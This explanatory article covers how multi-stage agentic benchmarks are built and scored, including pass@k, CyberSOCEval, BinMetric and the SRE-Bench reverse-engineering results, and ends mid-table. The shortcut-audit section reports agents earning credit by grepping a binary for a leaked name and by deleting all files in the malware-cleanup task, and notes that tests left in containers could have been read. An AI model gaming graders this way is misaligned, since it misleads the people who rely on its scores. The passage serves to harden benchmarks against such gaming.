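# Multi-stage agentic benchmarks: how long technical tasks are built, scored and interpreted

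## What is a multi-stage agentic benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In a multi-stage agentic benchmark, each task is a technical job. The AI system receives a working computer and a goal that takes several steps to reach, and it earns credit for the result, the steps along the way, or both. Examples include building the Linux kernel from source code, and working out what an undocumented program does and then writing a report about it. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a system that misunderstands the program can't report on it correctly.

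A static question-answer benchmark is simpler. The system answers each fixed question in a single response, and a grader compares the response with a key. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, treats the two kinds separately and excludes agentic evaluations from its best-practice document. According to the document, many of its practices also apply to agents, but agents raise extra questions about reliability, the software around the model and the set-up of the isolated computer they work on.

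### From single answers to whole jobs

The first tests asked for a single answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested models on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems in which the model wrote one Python function in one go from a description. Early tests of the command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer, were just as narrow. *TerminalWorld* (2026) traces them from NL2Bash (2018), where a model translated an English sentence into a shell command, to InterCode (2023), where it ran single commands and saw the feedback. Between 2023 and 2025, the tasks grew into multi-step jobs. According to *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the best system in early tests completed 14.41% of tasks on the realistic websites of WebArena (2023), against 78.24% for humans, and 12.24% of the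 369 desktop and web tasks in OSWorld (2024), against 72.36% for humans. SWE-bench moved programming tests from single functions to real problem reports in software repositories, and RE-Bench (2024) added seven research-engineering environments. Terminal-Bench (2025) launched with 80 command-line tasks and reported a best score of 43.2%, by Claude 4 Opus.

Agents have long since passed those scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 87.64% on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard on October 1, 2026. The maintainers have moved on to harder sets, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2% on the 66 tasks of version 4.0.

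### Agent, harness, environment, grader, budget

An **agent** is a language model that runs in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it reports that the task is finished or hits a limit. The model only produces text. The **harness**, or scaffold, is the software that turns this text into actions, feeds the results back and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes one example, Terminus 2, the reference harness released with Terminal-Bench 2.0. It requires the model to answer in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a field for whether the task is complete.

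A score therefore applies to a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and Peng and colleagues both say. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page charts every submitted pairing, but its leaderboard keeps only the best one for each model. Engineers also use the term "evaluation harness" for something different, the software that starts the runs, records them and collects the grades.

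The **environment** is the computer the agent works on. It is usually a container, an isolated and disposable system with its own files and programs that starts every run in the same state. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

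A **grader** decides what credit a run earns, and it can be a program, a language model or a person. Programs are cheap and give repeatable results, but they can reject a valid answer that their author did not foresee. A language model used as a grader, called a model judge, can grade free text, but its verdicts vary and it has to be calibrated against human graders. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

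The **budget** limits the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), steps, time or money that a run can use. Budgets differ widely. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed 90 minutes per task. Its runs averaged 88.9 minutes, so many must have reached the limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents a flat eight hours. According to Terminal-Bench, frontier models rarely or never reach that limit.

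### Repeated attempts and pass@k

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next because the model's output varies. Benchmarks therefore often report **pass@k**, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. When k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate.

Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead ran a larger number n, counted the c attempts that succeeded, and calculated for each task

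pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of five attempts. Those five attempts form ten pairs, three of which contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.7. The tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of 0.4 and calculate 1 − 0.6², which gives 0.64; Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

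Scores depend heavily on k, the number of attempts per problem. On HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100). The higher figure assumes that something can identify a correct attempt, as the benchmark's tests do. A user without such tests will get results closer to pass@1. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has a pass^3 of about 42% and a pass@3 of about 98%.

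### A task as a folder of files

Terminal-Bench tasks use the format of Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers. Terminal-Bench's *News* page dates the release of Harbor and Terminal-Bench 2.0 to November 7, 2025. A Harbor task is a folder with five parts. The last column of the table gives an example of each part for an invented task, in which an engineer needs to know how an old weather station's logging program, `wxlog`, reads its data, but only the compiled program survives.

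| Part | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | The goal, in ordinary language | Find out how `wxlog` reads its data files; save the layout as `findings.json` and a report as `report.md` |
| `environment/` | The recipe for the container image | The compiled program, three sample data files, analysis tools |
| `task.toml` | Time limits, processors, memory, network access | Two hours for the agent, ten minutes for the tests, no internet |
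| `solution/` | A script that does the job correctly | A script that writes the true layout and a sound report |
| `tests/` | The script that checks the work | A comparison of the findings with the original source code |

In a run, which Harbor calls a trial, the environment starts up, the agent works in it, and the verifier, Harbor's name for the grader, then examines what the agent has left behind, according to Harbor's *Overview*. The test script must write a numerical score to a reward file. Harbor's *Task Structure* gives 1 for success and 0 for failure as the typical values, but the script can also record fractions or several measures at once. Harbor copies the tests into the container only at run time. In the older Terminal-Bench format, task authors sometimes copied them into the image by accident, where an agent could have read them, according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*.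 Terminal-Bench 3.0 goes further and runs the grader in a separate container, which receives only the files the agent hands in, such as database snapshots, formal proofs and specifications recovered by reverse engineering.

The reference solution tests the task itself. Harbor can run it in place of the agent, and if it fails, either the solution or the tests are wrong. Li and colleagues required their reference solutions to earn a full score on every hidden check. Some of their tasks are games with many good lines of play, and for tasks like these a simulator can measure how far the agent got. But a working solution does not prove that the instruction is fair. Anthropic cites a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench: if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the tests check only one location, a competent agent can fail by saving it elsewhere.

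A benchmark can divide a task into stages only in the grader or in the task itself. Li and colleagues give the agent one overall goal, and the grader checks a set of subtasks after the run. Harbor's *Multi-step tasks*, announced in April 2026, gives the agent a separate instruction for each step, and a grader checks each step before the next begins. All steps share one container, so the files from one step remain for the next. In Harbor's example, the agent sets up a project, implements it and documents it. The run stops if the first step doesn't get full marks, because the later steps need a working setup. The choice of design affects what the task measures, since an agent with step-by-step instructions no longer has to plan the steps.

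### An illustrative job from start to finish

The `wxlog` job is a hypothetical example, not a task from a real benchmark. It has five stages, and the possible checks change from one stage to the next.

**Receive the program.** The agent finds the compiled file and the sample data in its container. Compiling turned the source code into machine instructions and removed the comments and most of the names that would have explained the program. There is little to check yet beyond whether the agent has correctly identified the file type and the processor the program runs on.

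**Inspect it.** The agent lists the readable text in the file and uses a disassembler, a tool that displays machine instructions in a form people can read. The agent looks for the part that opens the data files and concludes that each weather record is 16 bytes long. The task's author knows the correct length from the source code, so a program can check the agent's answer against it.

**Test hypotheses.** The agent's hypothesis is that the fifth and sixth bytes of a record hold the temperature in tenths of a degree. It changes those bytes in a copy of a sample file, runs `wxlog` on the copy and checks whether the printed temperature changes by the predicted amount. A grader can search the transcript for such an experiment. For a more demanding check, the grader can have the agent write its own reader for the format, then compare the reader's output with that of `wxlog` on data files the agent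 has never seen.

**Record the findings.** The agent writes each field's position, meaning and unit into `findings.json`, along with the evidence for it. This is the easiest stage to grade by program. The program can check each field separately, and a fixed format makes it simple to give partial credit.

**Write the report.** The engineer wants an explanation in prose, so comparing the output with an answer key is no longer enough. Anthropic suggests two checks for research agents that fit here, coverage and groundedness. Coverage is whether the report contains the facts that a good answer must include. Groundedness is whether the sources, which here would be the agent's own experiments, support the report's claims. Both checks usually need a model judge or a person.

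An early mistake carries through to the later stages. If the agent wrongly takes the records to be 14 bytes long, it will read every record after the first from the wrong place, and its findings and report will contain the error however well it writes them up. It can still recover if it runs an experiment on the second record, which would give an absurd temperature, and takes the result seriously.

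### Five meanings of "long horizon"

Researchers call jobs of this kind "long-horizon" tasks. Peng and colleagues point out that the phrase can refer to five different quantities:

- the minimum number of effective actions that the job requires;
- the number of milestones that a grader can verify separately;
- the depth of the dependency chain, meaning how many stages must follow one another;
- the duration of the agent's run;
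- the amount of earlier history that the model can see as it works.

The number of stages a task requires and the length of its longest chain of dependent stages (its dependency depth) often rise together, but they need not. Peng and colleagues contrast one hundred independent renames in a codebase with a migration that changes a database's schema (the definition of its tables), then the storage code, then the interface through which other programs reach the data, and finally the client programs that use it. The renames are a hundred stages with a dependency depth of one. A mistake in one leaves the others intact, and a single command might carry out all of them. The migration has only four stages, but each builds on the last, so a wrong schema undermines everything after it. Peng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report both numbers, though they concede that both depend on how the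 task's author divides the work.

The duration of a run is a poor measure of either, since it depends on the agent as much as the job. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 averaged 302 episodes, or turns of the loop, on the same 46 tasks for which the stronger GPT-5.5 averaged 208. Retries and dead ends lengthen a run without adding to the work required. The length of the visible history also depends on the harness. Trimming or summarising old output shortens the history but leaves the job the same, while keeping everything can make even the hundred renames depend on one another, because clutter from the early ones remains in the model's view. A sixth measure is human working time, the basis of the time-horizon measure. Two jobs that take a person equally long may still differ widely in how many stages they have and how closely those stages depend on one another.

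## What does it measure that a question-answer test does not?

Like the engineer with the `wxlog` program, security analysts often have to work out what a program does without its source code. Two benchmarks from 2025, CyberSOCEval and BinMetric, turn parts of this task into fixed questions. Both leave out work that an agent would have to do itself.

### Malware analysis as multiple choice

*CyberSOCEval*, a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 609 multiple-choice questions about malware and 588 questions about 45 written reports on attackers and their methods. To make the malware questions, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran samples of Windows malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The resulting logs list the processes the malware started, the files it produced and any suspicious behaviour the sandbox flagged. A language model,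 Llama 3.2 90B, wrote questions about the logs, and security experts checked each one and edited it where necessary.

The model under test receives the log and the question together. Several options can be correct, and the model gets credit only if it selects all of the correct ones and no others. Meta's documentation, *Malware Analysis*, also describes the Jaccard score, which gives partial credit. This is the number of options that appear in both the model's answer and the key, divided by the number that appear in either. If the key is A, C and D and the model answers A and C, it scores zero on the strict measure and two thirds on the Jaccard measure.

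On the strict measure, the models of the time got 23–34% of the malware questions right and 43–53% of the questions about reports. Picking one option at random would get 4.3% of the malware questions right, and choosing both the number of options and the options themselves at random would get 0.63%. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, did not have the advantage they had in mathematics and programming. The malware scores at launch were lower, at about 15–28% according to Cyber Security News. A Microsoft team then found a bug in the benchmark's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025.

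Some later users have skipped some or all of the malware questions. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives results only for the report questions, because a full malware prompt can reach 128,000 tokens and its models were trained on sequences of at most 8,000. *CT0* (2026) used 478 of the 609 malware questions. The model alias3-max got 142 of them exactly right (29.7%), with a Jaccard score of 0.573, so many of its wrong answers were partly right. It ran with low reasoning effort and a short output limit, so the result is a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 can do.

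### Binary analysis in six separate pieces

For *BinMetric*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled 20 open-source C projects, including the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, and removed the names from the compiled files. They then used IDA Pro, a commercial tool, to turn the machine code into assembly, its human-readable form, and into pseudocode that resembles C. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in six tasks, and software scores the answers.

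| Task | Questions | The model receives | It must produce | Average score of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-site reconstruction | 70 | Assembly with one function call marked | The call as it appeared in the source | 5.26% text overlap |
| Decompilation | 250 | The assembly of one function | Its C source code | 22.05% code similarity |
| Signature recovery | 250 | Pseudocode | The function's name, parameters and types | 18.75% text overlap |
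| Summarisation | 250 | Pseudocode | A short description | 23–36% on three text measures |
| Algorithm classification | 80 | Pseudocode | A category from a list | 53.23% correct |
| Assembly generation | 100 | A description in words | A working assembly program | 0.75% passed the tests |

The models are old, so these scores are only a historical baseline. GPT-4, the strongest overall, classified 83.75% of the algorithms correctly, but only 1% of its assembly programs worked. The text measures can also mislead, as Llama 2 7B's assembly programs had the highest text overlap with the reference programs (31.58%), but none passed the tests.

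Shang and colleagues justify their choice of tasks with a scenario in which a security team analyses suspected malware. The team reconstructs the function calls, decompiles the code, recovers names, summarises functions and identifies algorithms, then writes assembly to test its defences. Each step helps with the next. The benchmark removes this dependence by taking the pseudocode for the summaries from IDA Pro, so a model's decompilation errors don't carry over into its summaries. SRE-Bench, covered in the next section, gives agents binary analysis as a job to carry out.

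### What the agent has to do for itself

An agent doing the whole job has to choose what to look at, use tools, carry its findings forward, recover from errors and decide when to stop. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) showed in *APTBench* that fixed questions can test part of each ability. They took records of successful work by agents and people, cut them off at a chosen step and asked the model for the next one. The questions are for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and run as agents. The main limit of the method is that each question fixes everything that happened before the step it asks about.

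A multi-stage task measures whether the agent can choose what to look at. CyberSOCEval gives the model a finished log and a question that points to what matters in it. When Deason and colleagues cut the logs down to selected fields, scores showed no statistically significant change. *CT0* tried a first stage that selected evidence for the model, but this took extra time and did not improve accuracy. The test therefore measures little of the model's ability to find evidence. In the `wxlog` job, the agent has to produce the evidence itself, by thinking of changing two bytes and running the program again. A multiple-choice question could ask which experiment to run next, but the model would only have to recognise the right one.

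An agentic benchmark measures whether a model can operate tools. APTBench, a question-answer test, asks for the next command in 1,325 of its software questions. It accepts only an exact match with the recorded command, so it marks other commands wrong even if they work just as well. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 0% on the commands for fixing bugs, while the finished model was among the best at fixing real bugs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. Text answers can also hide a failure to act. In the security tests of Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b sometimes outlined how to solve a problem but never carried out the steps. It might still have earned full marks on a question about the right approach.

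A multi-stage task measures whether a model can carry findings forward from one stage to the next. A question can include a long history, and some in APTBench exceed 32,000 tokens, but the history comes from a successful run, so the model never has to work from its own mistakes. Long-document tests are also a poor guide to performance on agent tasks. Across ten models, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found only weak correlations between the two.

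One of Meta's tests falls between a question-answer test and a multi-stage task. Agents tried to break into ten practice machines, and whenever an agent failed a step, the testers gave it the correct result and let it try the next. The four models completed 41–54% of the steps on average, but none fully broke into any machine.

**Recovering from errors.** APTBench has 147 questions about problems that users met when they installed software. The model chooses a solution, and the base version of Kimi K2 chose correctly in 86% of cases. Each question describes the problem, but an agent that gets the record length wrong in `wxlog` may see no error message, only odd temperatures later. A question could include such a mistake in the history without pointing it out, then ask for the next step. This would test whether the model notices the mistake, but not whether an agent would run the experiment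 that reveals it.

**Deciding when to stop.** An agent must decide after every action whether to stop. If it stops too early, it hands in unfinished work, and if it stops too late, it wastes its budget. APTBench's web-research questions include stopping among the possible next steps, so a fixed question can test one such decision, but a wrong answer has neither consequence.

### What fixed questions do better

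Fixed questions are far cheaper to run than agentic tasks. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of various benchmarks for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A task from SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19, or about $595 for all 500. A question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, costs less than one cent, and questions with long documents cost up to 12 cents. Agentic benchmarks also need a working environment for each task, while most question sets need only access to the model.

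Because each question costs little, a question-answer benchmark can have many. One answer changes the CyberSOCEval malware score by 0.16 percentage points, while one task changes the score on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security contests, by 2.5 points. Deason and colleagues, who built CyberSOCEval, wanted automatic grading and enough questions to detect moderate differences between models. They accepted some loss of realism and chose multiple choice because it makes results easy to repeat and interpret. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) argues that static tests miss many agent failures but are still valuable because they are standardised, repeatable and easy to compare.

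Fixed questions also isolate knowledge. If a model sees the pseudocode of a sorting function and calls it encryption, it has misread the code. If an agent fails the `wxlog` job, it may have misread the code, misused the disassembler, lost an earlier finding or run out of time, or the harness may be at fault. Someone has to read the transcript to find out which, whereas BinMetric's six scores show directly which kind of question a model does badly on.

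An agent format does not guarantee that a test measures agent skills. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that, without any tools, some models could give a substantial share of the answers to BOTS v1, an old, public set of security investigations, perhaps because they had seen the answers in training.

### Do models that answer well also act well?

Several studies report that models do much better on knowledge questions than on the tasks themselves. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly answered 87.83% of multiple-choice questions about capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, but solved 19.5% of the actual puzzles. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of about 70% on knowledge questions and 20–40%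 in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time.

These gaps are weak evidence that the tests measure different abilities. Harder questions or easier puzzles would shrink the gaps without any change in the models. Comparing how the two kinds of test rank the models is more informative. Rank correlation measures how closely the rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

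Meta compared four models on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge and on Cybench, and the order nearly reversed between the two. Llama 4 Maverick came first on the multiple-choice test (70.5%) and last on Cybench, where it solved 7 of 40 problems with ten attempts at each. gpt-oss-120b came last on the multiple-choice test (61.4%) and first on Cybench, with 11 problems solved. With so few models and solved problems, the reversal could easily be chance.

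Qin and colleagues collected published scores for up to 12 models. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and writing short programs correlated only weakly with scores on four agent benchmarks, and most of the correlations were negative. For example, six models that scored 86–88% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, spanned a 30-point range on SWE-bench Verified. However, the MMLU scores are so close together that small errors can change the models' order, which pushes the correlations down. Comparing general scores from base models with agent scores from the finished versions also pushes them down, because differences in later training add noise.

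Questions about agent decisions seem to track agentic benchmarks more closely. Qin and colleagues found that APTBench correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified, though on fewer models. *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual understanding that agents need, has a rank correlation of only 0.59 with a sample of GPQA questions. But its spatial planning questions have a rank correlation of 0.895 with SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, across 12 models. The content of the questions may therefore matter more than whether the model can act.

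Song and colleagues tried to predict agent scores from models' answers to ordinary questions. They used 14 models, four agent benchmarks and 19 non-agentic ones. For each agent benchmark, their method selected the 100 most useful questions and fitted a formula to predict a model's score from its answers. They left out one model at a time, fitted the formula on the other 13 and predicted the missing model's score. The average error was 3.8 percentage points. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.81 across the benchmarks but was 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified.

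Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, including both agentic and question-answer tests, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

Small samples make all these figures unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between MMLU scores and one measure of agent safety fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

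### Why a high correlation can mislead

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate across AI models because newer models do better on both, just as height correlates with reading skill among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, since newer models generally have more training compute and do better at most things. A comparison that runs from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 will therefore produce high correlations even between tests of unrelated skills. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other is fairer, but leaves fewer models to compare.

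Developers may also improve separate abilities at the same time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single statistical component accounts for about half of the variation in scores across benchmarks. The article's "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability drives all the scores. Its "contingent" explanation is that developers work separately on each ability because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. A smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, separates computer-use and other agent tasks from vision and hard mathematics. Several Claude models score highest on it, which fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

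A question-answer test can predict a benchmark score without measuring the same skill. Of the 100 questions that Song and colleagues selected to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 involve images, many of them visual puzzles, although the benchmark contains only text. They explain that these questions separate the strongest models best, while most of the models can already answer the direct coding questions. Training a model on visual puzzles alone would raise its predicted score but probably wouldn't help it fix more bugs. Song and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for models unlike the 14 they used.

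Finally, rank correlation does not measure how high the scores are. Suppose four models correctly answer 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the questions about binary analysis, and complete 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the jobs, respectively. The rank correlation is 1. A security team could use the question scores to choose which model to try first, but would have to run the jobs to learn that this model fails four out of five.

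## How is a realistic binary-analysis benchmark built, and how do agents do on it?

SRE-Bench gives an agent a compiled program (a binary), a set of analysis tools and six tasks that require reverse engineering, which means working out what the program does. A team led from Columbia University built the benchmark with the testing company Vals AI and published the first results in August 2026.

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that a realistic test needs a program that is new to the model and about as large and well protected as the software analysts face at work. BinMetric's questions come from public projects such as SQLite, and a model that recognises SQLite can recall what an analyst would have to discover. With even a rough idea of a program's purpose, an agent knows what to look for. Because public software isn't new to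 models and short exercises don't match real software in size and protection, the team wrote everything from scratch, which took more than 5,000 hours of expert work.

### From 19 programs to 262 binaries

The benchmark has 19 private programs from five domains, written in C, C++, Rust and Go. They average 16,916 lines of code.

| Domain | Programs | What the agent gets besides the binary | What it must do |
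|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 4 | Five partial recordings of network traffic | Write a client that gets through every stage of a live server's protocol |
| Game | 4 | The player's manual | Trigger six hidden behaviours that normal play never reaches |
| File format | 4 | Six archives and their passwords | Write a decoder that restores the original files exactly |
| Malware | 4 | Nothing | Write a tool that removes six kinds of simulated infection and leaves harmless data alone |
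| Firmware | 3 | A connection to an emulated chip | Gain progressively fuller control of the fictional device |

The file-format domain is most similar to the `wxlog` job. The agent has to write a reader for an undocumented format, and the grader compares the output with the hidden originals.

Each binary has six tasks, which a program grades as passed or failed. In the archive domain, the tasks get steadily harder, and a decoder that can open the last archive can open them all. In the malware domain, each task covers a different kind of infection, so an agent can fail one and still pass the next. A score of three out of six can therefore mean that an agent completed half of one long job or three of six smaller ones.

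The 262 binaries come from compiling 19 programs in different ways. For each of the 16 programs outside the firmware domain, the team made eight ordinary builds, one for every combination of three choices: whether the compiler optimises the code, whether function names stay in the file, and whether the file contains the libraries it uses. Each of these programs also has eight builds with protection against analysis. The three firmware programs have two builds each, one optimised and one not. The total is 16 × 16 + 3 × 2 = 262 binaries, or 1,572 tasks.

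The protected builds imitate commercial software and malware, whose makers often try to keep analysts out. The team wrote 44 protective techniques in more than 27,000 lines of code. These techniques encrypt parts of the program until it needs them, detect when someone is observing it and plant misleading names, all without changing what the program does. The team also tried adding notices that asked AI agents to decline the work, but left them out of the benchmark. GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices in a single step, and in one configuration the notices helped reveal where the protected code was.

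### Reference solutions and shortcut audits

Every program has a private reference solution that scores six out of six. The team can rerun this solution after each change to check that the tasks are still solvable, but doing so doesn't reveal whether agents could earn credit without analyzing the program. To check for that, the team ran agents using Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Astra on unfinished versions of the tasks with the real grader.

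In one early build of a program, the internal name of a hidden behaviour was still readable in the binary, and an agent found the trigger by searching the file for text. The team removed the name and added a check that rejects any build with a similar leak. In the malware domain, a cruder shortcut was to delete everything, so the grader now plants harmless data next to the infection and gives a point only if that data survives. A tool that changes anything that predates the infection scores zero on all six tasks.

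Some graders also create new keys or secrets for every run, so an answer copied from one run fails in the next. The agent's container holds no grading code or reference solutions, and the agent gets no feedback on its score as it works. The audits make shortcuts less likely, but they can only find shortcuts that the auditing agents tried.

### Results for the public models

Spence and colleagues tested eight models as customers would get them, with the developers' cybersecurity safeguards on. Each model ran in the mini-SWE-agent harness at its highest reasoning effort, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. Some runs produced nothing to grade because the model refused the task or its history outgrew the context window. The researchers calculated scores from the gradable runs only. The table adds each model's score as a share of all 262 binaries.

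| Model | Gradable runs | Mean score (of 6) | Fully solved | Share of gradable | Share of all 262 | Scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% | 118 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 148 |
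| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 166 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 160 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 217 |

The treatment of ungraded runs matters most for GPT-6-Astra, which often refused on safety grounds. If its 81 ungraded runs count as zero, its mean score falls from 5.55 to about 3.8, only slightly above GPT-5.6-Sol's 3.6 on the same basis. The public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), counts unfinished runs as zero. An average that includes those zeros is more useful to a customer who wants the work done, while the average over gradable runs better shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

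The refusals also changed the mix of graded tasks, because GPT-6-Astra had no gradable run on any of the 64 game binaries or the six firmware binaries. In later runs without safeguards, it fully solved about 68% of the games per attempt, against 88% or more in every other domain. The 82.3% figure therefore excludes the model's weakest domain.

A model's mean score doesn't always reflect how many tasks it fully solves. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 3.52 out of six on games but fully solved none of them. Models with similar full-solve rates can also differ in how often they score zero. Fable 5.1 fully solved almost as large a share of its gradable binaries as GPT-5.6-Sol, but it scored zero on 43% of them, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

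Agents that cost more to run did not necessarily score higher. GPT-6-Astra made 61 model calls and cost $13.50 per binary, while GPT-5.6-Sol made 196 calls and cost $42.50. GLM-5.2 cost $26.60 per binary and averaged 0.21 points.

### What makes a binary hard for an agent

Compiler optimisation rearranges code to make it run faster, which usually makes it harder for people to follow. It barely affected the four strongest models, and building the libraries into the file also had little effect on them. When function names were removed, the four weakest models lost 50–71% of their score, three of the stronger models lost 10–15%, and GPT-6-Astra lost nothing.

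DAPLab, the Columbia group that hosts the project's page, took the small effect of optimisation as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code means. At the time, only the first five models had results. The small effect is weak evidence for this view, because an analyst who read machine code fluently would also be little affected by optimisation. The losses from missing names are better evidence, and they suggest that the weaker models rely on surface clues but that GPT-6-Astra does not.

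Protection had by far the largest effect. On binaries otherwise built the same way, it lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's mean score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6-Astra lost only 0.10 points, but its cost per point was about 1.5 times as high as on unprotected binaries. Until this new model was tested, it would have been reasonable to conclude that protection roughly halves even the best agent's score.

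Malware was the hardest domain for most models, partly because the grading is strict and partly because models misunderstood the assignment. In a separate test, the team added one sentence to the malware instructions explaining how the grader judges a cleanup. Opus 5.5's full-solve rate on the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%, the equivalent of about 15 more binaries. Mythos 5.1 gained only 0.6 percentage points.

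### Runs without safeguards or budget limits

OpenAI and Anthropic models also ran in a setting that customers cannot use, with the safeguards off and no budget limit. The OpenAI models used Codex and the Anthropic models used Claude Code, their developers' own coding agents. The 16,768 attempts would have cost about $566,000 at the estimated prices. The table shows pass@1, counting only full solves, at four levels of reasoning effort, and pass@4 at the highest level.

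| Model | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum | Pass@4 at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 72.2% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 59.9% | 66.8% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10.5% | 23.1% | 43.4% | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 5.8% | 16.7% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not run | not run | not run | 53.9% | 61.8% |

Raising GPT-5.6-Sol's effort setting from medium to maximum increased its output about eightfold, from 28,900 to 241,500 tokens per attempt, and its success rate almost tenfold. A result for this model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting. But using a stronger model helped more than raising the effort. GPT-6-Astra did better at medium effort, with 34,200 tokens per attempt, than GPT-5.6-Sol did at maximum.

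GPT-5.6-Sol solved 31.5% of its gradable binaries in the public setting and 55.8% here. Refusals explain little of the gap, since only eight of its public runs were ungradable. The harness and the budget limits both differed between the two settings, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

### Choosing among four attempts

GPT-6-Astra fully solved 260 of the 262 binaries at least once in four attempts, a pass@4 of 99.2%. This does not necessarily mean the benchmark is solved, because making use of any pass@k result requires a way to recognise the correct attempt, and here only the private grader could do that.

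In the data behind the figure, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 191 binaries and in none on two. On the other 69, it succeeded in three attempts for 33 binaries, two for 23 and one for 13. A user who picked one of the four attempts at random would get a correct answer 88.0% of the time, which is the pass@1 rate. Spence and colleagues did not test whether an agent could choose better than that, but they suggest that a future test could make the agent choose one of its four answers before any are graded.

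Some jobs probably make it harder than others to choose the correct attempt. A user can open the files a decoder has restored and see whether they make sense, but a cleanup tool that has missed part of an infection may leave no visible sign. Voting among the attempts would be awkward because most of the answers are programs, which can differ in every line and still be correct. On 13 binaries, the correct attempt would also be outnumbered three to one.

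### Is it size or secrecy that makes the programs hard?

Writing 19 large programs from scratch takes a lot of effort, so the team tested whether an easier design would have worked. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.5 the same kind of task, decoding a compressed file format, on three different programs, each in the same eight unprotected builds.

| Program | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.5 | Cost per binary | Time per binary |
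|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private compressor, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 solved | 8 of 8 solved | $0.90–1.60 | 5–7 minutes |
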